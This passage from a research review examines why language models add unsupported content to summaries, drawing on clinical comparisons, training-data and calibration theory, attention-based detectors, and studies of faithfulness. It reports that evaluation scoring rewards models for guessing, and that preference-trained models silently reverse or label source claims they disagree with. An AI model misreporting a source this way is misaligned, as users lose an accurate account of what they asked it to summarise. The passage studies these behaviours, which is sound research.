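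*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern for omissions. Seven general practitioners invented 70 patient records, and a clinician and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other clinicians from the group rated each pair. They scored the clinicians' summaries slightly higher overall, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. They thought GPT-4's summaries were less likely to leave out important information but had more superfluous detail.

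In their comments, the raters identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They called only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a diabetes drug was increased because the patient's condition was worsening, but according to the record, it was increased because the patient tolerated the lower dose. These counts are probably too low, because they come from optional comments rather than a systematic search for errors. The comparison was also hardly blind, since the raters guessed correctly in about 90% of cases whether a person or GPT-4 had written a summary.

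*Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 made fewer errors than medical experts across three summarisation tasks. When an expert added a urinary tract infection to a patient's list of problems, one physician commented that the human "is hallucinating". A later review, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, questions whether the study's design supports the claim that models can outperform experts.

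Commercial tools have done worse in some tests. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a comparison of 18 human note takers with 11 AI scribes, programs that write up recorded consultations. Raters preferred the human notes in all five test cases. According to HealthDay, the scribes lost the most points on thoroughness, which suggests that omissions were a large part of the problem.

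One comparison from cancer research favours models. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that 40.6% of the facts in human-written lay summaries lacked support in the source, against 9.6% in scientific summaries written by models. But a lay summary has to explain terms and provide background that a scientific summary can take for granted, and Stenzl and colleagues think these explanations account for much of the gap.

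The checking method probably widened the gap between the human and model summaries. Each fact was compared only with the article's title and abstract, so a correct fact from the body would count as unsupported. The human and model summaries also covered different articles. The judges were five language models that had all written some of the summaries, although their joint verdicts agreed fairly well with human experts' verdicts. The 40.6% figure therefore does not show that people invent falsehoods more often than models do. A fairer test would compare lay summaries of the same articles by people and models, checked against the full text.

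### What a true addition can misreport

The emergency notes also show how a true addition can still do harm. If a physician documents a normal ear examination without looking, and the patient's ears happen to be normal, the description is true, but the note misleads the next physician into thinking that somebody checked them. Similarly, if a consultation summary adds a correct diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned, a reader may believe that the patient has been told.

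How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the text. Adding Juncker's full title to a news summary helps someone who wants to learn about European politics, but slightly misleads someone who wants to know what the journalist wrote. Background that helps a patient understand a cancer study may only lengthen the text for an oncologist. Stenzl and colleagues would like a method that automatically separates acceptable additions from unacceptable ones, but it would need information about the reader.

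Summaries with the same total score can also differ in ways that users care about. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians and the model, because the model's greater conciseness made up for its lower completeness. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright.

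## How training teaches models to add content

The evidence mostly suggests that additions come from faults in the training data, though models trained on cleaner data still add some content. Developers can hope to remove additions caused by the data by training models differently. But if additions follow from the way language models work, anyone who cannot accept them will have to check the output.

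### Reference texts that contain more than their sources

Developers train a model for a task such as summarisation on examples that each pair a source with a human-written reference text. Paying people to write hundreds of thousands of reference texts is expensive, so researchers often pair existing texts with something that resembles a source.

XSum, the news dataset that Maynez and colleagues used, contains 226,711 BBC articles. The journalist's introductory sentence serves as the "summary" of each article, and the rest of the article is the source. Journalists need not repeat a fact from the introduction later in the article, so the source may not contain it.

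Other tasks have the same problem. A common collection of biographies pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia article with the article's opening sentence, which may give a nationality or occupation that the box lacks. Collections of match reports pair a table of statistics with a journalist's account of the game, which may also mention an injury or last week's result.

Most of what these writers added is probably true, because they knew things that the paired source does not contain. Training gives the model only the source and the finished text.

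### What log loss rewards

Training adjusts a model to reduce its log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token of the reference text. The formula has no term for whether the source supports a token. Maynez and colleagues point out that this training does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the source.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a training set contains many restaurant records without a price, and 30% of their descriptions mention a price anyway. Nothing in a record indicates which descriptions do so. Let q be this share and m the probability that the model gives to mentioning a price. The average loss from this choice is

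loss = −q ln m − (1 − q) ln(1 − m)

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means q/m = (1 − q)/(1 − m), and therefore m = q.

| Model's probability of mentioning a price | Average loss when q = 30% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

A model that almost never mentions a price missing from the input has more than twice the loss of one that mentions it 30% of the time. At a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite. If the program samples tokens according to their probabilities, the trained model will mention a price in about 30% of such descriptions. If the program always picks the more probable option, the model will never mention a price when the probability is 30%, but will always mention one when it is 60%.

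The model cannot learn which price is right, either. Suppose the writers knew the restaurants, and half of the restaurants were cheap, 30% moderate and 20% expensive. The loss is lowest if the model names the three prices in these proportions. A price drawn this way is correct with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. About 19% of the descriptions (0.3 × 0.62) would then give a false price, even though every price in the training texts was true.

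If no training text mentioned a missing price, q would be zero, and so would the best value of m. In this example, deleting the unsupported phrases from the training texts fixes the problem.

### Models and journalists in 2020

Maynez and colleagues provide early evidence that models learn to add unsupported content. They took 500 random articles from the XSum test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by neural systems trained on XSum. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words that the article did not support.

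The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked. "Extrinsic" (brought in from outside the article) and "intrinsic" (reworked from the article) have their 2020 meanings here.

| Writer | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN (can copy words from the article) | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| TCONVS2S (uses the article's topics) | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
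| TRANS2S (starts from random settings) | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| BERTS2S (starts from a pretrained model) | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The models added outside material nearly as often as the journalists they had learned from. Annotators looked up the models' unsupported summaries on Wikipedia and Google and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Nobody checked the journalists' additions, which the researchers presumed to be true. As in the example with prices, the models had learned to add information without learning the facts needed to make it accurate.

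Cao and colleagues later found that about half of BART's additions were true. They judged each name or number separately, whereas the 2020 study counted a whole summary as false if it contained even one false detail. BART was also a stronger model than the ones tested in that study.

The similar rates do not prove that the reference texts were the cause, because the study did not train a model on cleaned summaries for comparison. The models can't have learned all of their errors from the journalists' summaries, because they misused material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text before it learns the task, also made a difference. BERTS2S and TRANS2S have much the same design, but the pretrained BERTS2S wrote more summaries that were faithful or at least true (34.7% against 25.3%).

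These rates are a poor guide to how often current models add content, because all of these systems are long out of date and the task of writing a one-sentence introduction to a news story encourages adding outside material.

### Cleaner texts, filters and preferences

Researchers have tried to remove the mismatch by editing the reference texts. For ToTTo, a 2020 collection of table descriptions, annotators took sentences from Wikipedia and deleted whatever the accompanying table did not support. Models trained on ToTTo still often added unsupported phrases, so mismatched reference texts cannot be the only cause.

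Discarding pairs in which the reference text contains additions takes less work. If XSum's 204,045 training summaries resemble the 500 that the annotators checked, only 23%, or about 47,000, would remain. The remaining articles might also be unusual, for instance because their journalists repeated the main facts.

Developers can instead filter a model's outputs. Maynez and colleagues used a classifier to estimate whether an article entails a summary, then picked the highest-scoring summary from the four systems for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone to 31.5%. Training the classifier further on the annotators' verdicts raised the share only to 31.7%. Such a filter cannot help when all the candidate summaries contain additions.

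More recently, researchers have trained models on comparisons between texts. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) took good summaries and made a bad version of each by replacing names with false ones, paraphrasing sentences and inserting unsupported information. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the good version more probable relative to the bad one. Unlike log loss on reference texts, which only rewards imitation, this method also penalises particular errors.

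The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The table gives their faithfulness scores, on which higher is better.

| Parameters | Before training | After ordinary training on good summaries | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

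Preference training helped the smallest model most. An LLM judge rated that model's summaries as no less complete than before, so the model had not simply learned to write less. For the two larger models, preference training was no better than ordinary training on good summaries. Model size mattered far more than either kind of training, since the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored much higher than the trained 0.5-billion-parameter one.

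For preference training to work, the bad summaries had to be close to the good ones. The smallest model scored 0.77 when the bad summaries combined false names with a little unsupported content, but 0.71 when they combined false names with a lot of it, which is worse than with no preference training. Lakara and colleagues think that if the two versions differ too much, a model can learn to recognise differences in style and give less weight to faithfulness.

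Other researchers have built the penalty into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes recent proposals that penalise hallucinations or reward truthful answers. The choice of what to reward matters a great deal, because preference training for other goals can lead models to alter what a source says.

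### Why some errors are statistically expected

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a language model will make some errors even if its training data contain none. Their argument starts from the difference between predicting text and generating it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People post many such sentences, so a good predictor has to treat them as likely. But if a model makes up such a sentence, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

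The argument concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the kind of text they learned from. Training by log loss tends to produce calibration. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that a model has no way to infer a fact it has not seen, Kalai and Vempala proved that with a probability of at least 99%

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

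Here M is the share of the n facts in the training data that appear exactly once. The last two terms are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the training data are large.

M estimates how much the training data missed. If half of all posts about lunch in a huge collection occur only once, the next post will probably be new about half the time. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about half of its probability for posts it has never seen, and nearly all the posts it could invent are false. *Innovation* (2026) states that a calibrated model hallucinates about as often as new facts would appear in the text. If facts recur often, as the titles of published books do, the theorem gives no reason to expect errors.

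Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of every kind. They turn a language model into a classifier that decides whether a text is valid. Let V be the set of plausible valid texts and E the set of plausible erroneous ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The classifier calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test consists half of valid texts and half of random errors, and err_iiv is the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The main inequality is

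err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error and δ measures miscalibration. In words, a calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether a text is valid, provided there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

For the proof, suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts because the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives all texts at or below this threshold the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E| to this total, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of two appears because valid texts make up half of the classifier's test.

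The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, always gives a date, and assigns the same probability to each of 365 days. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. The model is calibrated in the required sense, and the inequality gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

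Even for facts recalled from memory, this result does not make errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues apply it to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", though this makes the model less calibrated. They add that a program that answers questions from a database and a calculator, and declines all others, never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

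### When the answer is in the source

The birthday is hard because the model has no access to it. The Cotto record from the E2E competition is different, since anyone can see that it has no price. The inequality has a version for prompts, in which the model and the classifier both receive a context:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

V_c and E_c are the valid and erroneous responses to context c. If the context is a record, a good model should be able to tell supported descriptions from unsupported ones. Then err_iiv is close to zero and the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

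Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical argument that models must add content to a source, because anyone who can check an output against the source can filter out unsupported outputs. They note that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported a larger reduction in errors of this kind than in errors about the world, which fits this reasoning.

However, a filter depends on reliable checks of whether the input supports the output. Checking a coffee shop's record is easy, but people disagree about what a news article supports. The theorem also allows for models that handle information in their input badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained the answer, but the model receives text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted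 correctly. Fixing errors of this kind requires a better model, which no theorem rules out.

The theorem's assumption of error-free training data does not fit these tasks either. When summaries are judged by faithfulness to the input, even a true fact added by a journalist counts as an error, so XSum contains many errors. A calibrated model will reproduce them, for the reason shown in the log-loss example. Calibration is therefore part of the explanation in both cases, but the remedies differ. Editors can delete a price from a training text if the record lacks it, but editing the existing texts cannot supply a birthday that none of them contains.

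Cleaning the training texts for a single task does not remove the effects of pretraining. Ordinary documents constantly introduce facts that the preceding sentences do not imply, and a model pretrained on them learns to do the same. This may be one reason why models trained on ToTTo's cleaner sentences still added unsupported content.

### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could suppress these habits, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers select models by such scores, so models that guess have an advantage.

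*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four leading models of late 2025. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. In a second condition, each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

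| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with comparison | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The comparison cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

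Kalai and colleagues propose deducting L points for an error and stating the penalty in the question. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. When they stated the scoring in the questions, models that compared their confidence with this threshold scored higher than those that did not, at every penalty they tried.

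Leaving a detail out of a summary corresponds to abstaining. The invented price from earlier was correct 38% of the time. If a test gave one point for a correct price and ignored false ones, including the price would gain 0.38 points on average. If the test also deducted one point for a false price, including it would lose 0.24 points on average. A test that compares the summary with its source should penalise the price even when it is true.

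Whether a model is rewarded for guessing in summaries therefore depends on how developers score summaries. The ten tests mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, and none specifically checks summaries against their sources. A model that has learned to guess in exams may well do the same in summaries, but the SimpleQA experiment cannot show this. The argument applies more directly when someone asks for information that a document lacks, such as Cotto's price range. Kalai and colleagues note that giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because the scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

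### General impossibility proofs

Some papers make the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate, however it is trained. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves this with diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof lists all the models and all the inputs, then constructs a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first input, the second model's answer to the second input, and so on.

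| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. If each model gets infinitely many turns, it is wrong infinitely often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same proof and acknowledges that the proof assumes a truth defined outside the set of models.

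Critics accept the mathematics but dispute its relevance. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to calling every error a hallucination and argues that the risk comes from situations unlike those in training. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but argues that the probability of a hallucination can still be made negligible, because the inputs that cause errors may almost never occur, even if there are infinitely many of them. For example, a model that failed only on documents longer than a billion words would never fail in a hospital.

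A simpler objection is that the proofs don't apply to additions to a source. They rely on a truth designed to defeat the models, whereas the rule for a faithful description is fixed in advance: include only what the record supports. The strongest theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* covers every computable model, so its reasoning also applies to rule-based generators. Yet one such generator, the three-line restaurant template, follows this rule for every record in its format.

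## How models come to add content while generating

What a model learned in training competes with the source to influence each token it writes. Researchers call this learned information parametric knowledge because the model stores it in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model may add content when parametric knowledge outweighs the source, or when the source contains nothing that competes with it.

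Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores a and b, the first gets the probability

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a record wrongly gives Chopin's birthplace as Japan, and a model has just written "Chopin was born in". The record adds 5 to the score of "Japan", while the texts about Chopin in the training data add 3 to the score of "Poland". The model then has a 12% chance of writing "Poland", which contradicts the record. If the record has no birthplace, nothing raises the score of "Japan", and the same 3 points from training give "Poland" a 95% chance.

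An association too weak to override a source can therefore be strong enough to fill a gap in it. To fill the gap, the model must first begin a sentence about the birthplace. Nothing in the record prompts such a sentence, but biographies usually contain one. Real networks do not simply add the two influences, because the influences interact before the network computes the scores.

### True, swapped and invented names

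Researchers can separate the two influences by keeping the structure of a record and changing only the names. For the 2024 data-to-text competition that Huidrom and colleagues entered, the organisers prepared versions of the data with true, swapped and invented names. Parametric knowledge agrees with the record when the names are true and conflicts with it when they are swapped. When the names are invented, the model has learned nothing about the person or place, so additions have to come from more general habits, such as including details that biographies usually mention.

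*Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*, by Jobanputra and Demberg, reports how people rated the three best systems. The table gives the scores for absence of additions on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged over the competition's two datasets. The example triples are made up.

| Names | Example | SaarLST | DipInfo-UniTo | DCU-NLG-PBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) | 5.88 | 5.82 | 5.52 |
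| Swapped | (Chopin, birthplace, Japan) | 5.34 | 5.55 | 5.09 |
| Invented | (Arlen Voss, birthplace, Tarvia) | 5.76 | 5.43 | 5.32 |

All three systems did worse on swapped names than on true ones, as we would expect if parametric knowledge interferes. But the raters also marked the swapped texts 0.2 to 0.4 points lower for grammar, so the strange content may have led them to give lower marks in general. Only SaarLST's marks fell much more for additions than for grammar.

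SaarLST, Jobanputra and Demberg's own system, finds training examples whose properties match those of the record and shows them to a language model. Jobanputra and Demberg suggest that these examples help the model favor the input over conflicting knowledge. Yet SaarLST lost the most on swapped names, and DipInfo-UniTo did better than SaarLST on those names in both datasets.

No system scored close to the maximum of 7 on invented names. Raters may rarely give full marks, but the scores suggest that some additions do not require remembered facts about the subject. Counts of additions are more informative than ratings, and the comparison with rule-based generators below gives these counts for swapped-name data.

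### Inside the network

Most language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on information mainly from the tokens with high weights. The feed-forward network then transforms the result using its learned parameters. Researchers think that the feed-forward networks store much of what a model has learned about the world. If so, the attention heads correspond roughly to the source and the feed-forward networks to parametric knowledge.

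*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies attention heads, called retrieval heads, that carry information from the input to the output. The researchers switched off the most important of these heads in a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long inputs, then tested whether the model could find a sentence hidden in a long text. It did much worse and began to hallucinate, whereas switching off random other heads made no difference. This is good evidence that the model depends on retrieval heads to use a long source, but it does not show whether those heads are failing when an intact model adds unsupported content.

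*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) also uses retrieval heads, but in training. Its method uses direct preference optimisation to favour a normal model's responses over those from a copy with the retrieval heads switched off. Four models from three families got better at handling long inputs. This too is an intervention, but better long-context performance does not necessarily mean that the models add less unsupported content.

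*The balance between copying and stored knowledge.* *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined attention heads and feed-forward networks in Llama 2 7B, using responses based on source texts that people had labelled as truthful or hallucinated. A context score measured how closely each generated token resembled the parts of the source that an attention head attended to most. A knowledge score measured how much a feed-forward network changed the model's prediction of the next token.

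Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. In the later layers, knowledge scores were higher in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues combined the scores into a detector:

risk = α × (knowledge scores of selected later layers) − β × (context scores of selected copying heads)

The weights α and β come from fitting the formula to labelled responses. The better of two versions ranked a random hallucinated response above a random truthful one 75% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 82% of the time for Llama 2 13B, compared with 50% by chance. The balance between the scores therefore helps distinguish hallucinated responses from truthful ones, but it leaves many hallucinations unexplained.

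These results are correlations. To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues added noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. However, they did not count the hallucinations in the altered models' outputs in this experiment.

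A further intervention addressed that question more directly by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the later feed-forward networks whenever the risk passed a threshold during generation. GPT-4o rated the modified models somewhat more truthful than the originals. The balance between copying heads and feed-forward networks therefore seems to influence hallucinations, although the labels count both additions and contradictions as hallucinations.

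Two of their findings do not fit the explanation that remembered facts simply override the source. Heads often attended to the right passage, but the network lost the information later. Knowledge scores were also lower when the model had learned the right answer than when it had not and hallucinated. A high score may therefore reflect guessing more than recall.

*Attention to the source.* *Lookback Lens* (2024) uses a simpler measure, which needs only the attention weights:

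lookback ratio = average weight on input tokens / (average weight on input tokens + average weight on output tokens so far)

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a 1,000-token document and 40% to the 50 tokens written so far. The average attention per token is 0.0006 for the document and 0.008 for the output, so the ratio of the document's average to the sum of the two averages is 0.07. If the document's share rises to 90%, the ratio rises to 0.31. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models through their attention, states that a token is more likely to be a hallucination if the model attends mainly to its own earlier output when producing it.

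A classifier trained on these ratios worked better when the task changed, for instance from answering questions to summarising, than one trained on the network's internal states. *Lookback Lens* also describes using the classifier to choose the safest of several candidate continuations. This changes which text the program keeps but not how the model attends to the source, so low attention to the source could be a symptom of an addition instead of its cause. A model about to write something absent from the source has nothing there to attend to.

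Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, used six open models to compare such measures with methods that sample ten answers to the same question and check whether they agree. The agreement methods worked well for questions asked without a source passage, but generally failed when the answer had to come from a passage, including when the passage did not contain it. A likely reason is that a model can give the same unsupported answer every time. Average attention to the input was a better signal for these passage-based questions.

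This evidence is also correlational, and attention signals differ between heads. Hajji and colleagues describe earlier work in which certain heads attended less to the preceding token when a model was about to make an error, so heavy attention to the model's own output is not always a sign of error.

### Additions that lead to further additions

Once a model has written a token, all later tokens depend on it. If TGEN had kept writing after giving Cotto a "low price range", it could have gone on to recommend Cotto to students on a budget, which would fit the text so far even though the record has no price. Hajji and colleagues assume that errors can compound in this way but do not measure how often this happens.

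Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence in a 20-sentence summary has a 1% chance of containing an addition. Summaries would then average 0.20 additions. If the first addition raises the chance to 10% for every later sentence, the average rises to 0.36. The share of summaries with at least one addition stays at 18%, so a study that counts only affected summaries would miss the difference. The three-line restaurant template does not have this problem because it fills each slot from the record, regardless of what the other slots contain.

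A form with fixed headings can prompt the first addition. Notes of medical consultations often have headings such as "Allergies" and "Family history". In the texts a model learned from, such headings usually have something written under them. A heading therefore probably makes the model more likely to write something under it, even if nobody mentioned the subject, much as the words "Chopin was born in" make a place name likely.

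One remedy is to let the model write "not discussed". Another is to have a program delete headings that do not apply, as the restaurant template deletes empty lines. But the program would first have to determine what the conversation covered, which is much harder than checking whether a field in a record is empty.

### Wording that leaks from the instructions

A model's input usually includes instructions as well as the source, and sometimes definitions or worked examples. Wording from the instructions, definitions or examples can end up in the output as if it came from the source.

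This happened in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, where Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models transcripts of psychiatric interviews with healthy volunteers and people at high risk of psychosis. For each of 15 kinds of symptom, the models had to score severity and frequency from 0 to 6 and write a short summary of the evidence. The prompts included scoring guidance and an instruction to rely strictly on explicit evidence in the interview.

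Two experts checked a random tenth of the reports by Llama 3.3 70B, about 470. In about 13 of these (2.7%), they found invented content that affected a score. Most of it stated that the symptoms were distressing or disrupted the person's daily life, which the scoring guidance mentioned but the interviewees had not reported. The experts counted only additions that affected a score, so the total may have been higher.

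Zhu and colleagues also added example cases from an assessment manual to some prompts. This did not improve the scores, and in some reports the models attributed symptoms from the examples to the interviewee.

The models tended to score mild symptoms too high. Such leakage may have contributed, since it could make a healthy person appear ill, but it was probably not the main reason. When the experts examined the 15 cases with the largest scoring errors, they most often found that the model had treated ordinary experiences, such as mistrust after being bullied, as symptoms.

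Attention-based detectors might miss wording leaked from the scoring guidance. The guidance is part of the input, so attending to it raises the lookback ratio just as attending to the interview does. A detector would have to distinguish the interview from the rest of the input to catch such wording. Developers could also try having the model summarise the interview before it receives the guidance.

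### Sources that conflict with what a model learned

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a source conflicts with their training. They wrote 940 pairs of fictitious research announcements, averaging 264 words. The two announcements in each pair differ only in their central claim. In one pair, researchers confirm that the Earth orbits the Sun in one announcement and that the Sun orbits the Earth in the other.

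The study covered 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models, some of them from intermediate stages of training. Each checkpoint summarised every document in one sentence. An LLM judge decided whether the summary reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. In a check of 100 summaries, the judge's verdicts on faithfulness always matched the majority of five human annotators. The main measure was

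faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with the model's knowledge − share when it conflicts

Every checkpoint had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, but the gap was close to zero for disputed political, moral and scientific claims. This supports the idea that a model overrides a source only where training has given it a firm answer.

Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with 26 points for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B. In the *TrueBrief* tests of the previous section, however, larger models were more faithful. Both results can be true because ordinary sources rarely contradict well-known facts. When the claims agreed with the models' knowledge, every checkpoint summarised at least 94% of the documents faithfully.

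*Growth in preference training.* For four models, Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each stage of training that follows pretraining.

| Model | After training on example answers | After preference training | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

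Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data mark faithful summaries of false or offensive claims as the worse answers. They tested part of this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety-related examples. Those examples explain only part of the gap. Removing them reduced the gap after preference training from 40.4 to 32.9 points on documents about health misinformation, false science and social prejudice, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on factual and mathematical documents.

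In another experiment, they repeated preference training on pairs that favoured faithful summaries of conflicting sources. This halved Tulu 3 8B's gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, but they did not check whether the model became less safe or less capable. *TrueBrief* also used direct preference optimisation to make models more faithful, so the choice of preferred answers seems to matter more than the method.

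The gap mainly measures changes to what a source claims, and most of these changes are not additions. The table breaks down Tulu 3 70B's summaries of the 940 documents that conflict with the model's knowledge.

| What the summary does | Relation to the source | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the claim unchanged | Faithful | 92.9% | 65.5% |
| Weakens the claim, e.g. "claims" for "confirmed" | Alteration | 3.5% | 3.6% |
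| Inserts a label such as "falsely" | Addition | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Reports the claim, then corrects it | Contradiction from outside knowledge | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Reverses the claim without notice | Contradiction | 2.8% | 23.9% |

Summaries with inserted labels became about eight times as common, but still made up only about a seventh of the unfaithful summaries. Most of the growth in unfaithful summaries came from claims that the model reversed without indicating it. A reader can at least see the word "falsely", though not that the model added it. Few real documents present absurd claims as the findings of large studies, as these announcements do, so the percentages do not estimate how often models insert such labels in ordinary use.

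To prevent such changes, Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or opinions. With no general system prompt, this instruction reduced the share of GPT-4o summaries with inserted labels from 3.8% to 0.3%. Overall faithfulness improved in most of the 15 models tested but fell in four. It fell most in Gemma 3 12B, because the instruction also stopped the model from adding separate disclaimers, which had let it dispute a claim without misreporting it.

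They also compared Gemma 3 27B's internal state on the two versions of each document and found a pattern that accounted for most of the difference. One end of the pattern was associated with phrases such as "according to", and the other with words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". When they removed the pattern from the internal state in 30 selected cases, 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful and one faithful summary became unfaithful.

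This is evidence that the pattern helps cause the model to override a source. But the cases were few and hand-picked, and they were scored by keyword search. In a different set, scored by an LLM judge, only four of six unfaithful summaries became faithful.

### Effects of step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons before summarising could use the extra text to check its facts against the source, or to justify not reporting what the source contains. Zahraei and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

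The faithfulness gap widened in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, though by about one point or less in five of them. The largest gap was Llama 3.1 70B's, which grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap hardly changed, but only because the model became less faithful to both kinds of document. With reasoning, it faithfully summarised 10% of the documents that conflicted with its knowledge and 42% of those that agreed with it. It often described the documents as fabricated or satirical.

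A wider gap did not necessarily mean more additions. On the conflicting documents, reasoning reduced the share of summaries with inserted labels from 5.2% to 1.5% for GPT-4o and from 5.0% to 1.8% for the preference-trained Tulu 3 70B. Tulu weakened claims more often instead.

On 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, by contrast, reasoning made all seven models tested more faithful, reducing unfaithful summaries from 41% to 31% on average. But inserted labels became more common in four of the models and less common in two. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they rose from 5.5% to 14.9%. The effect of reasoning on additions therefore seems to depend on both the model and the source.

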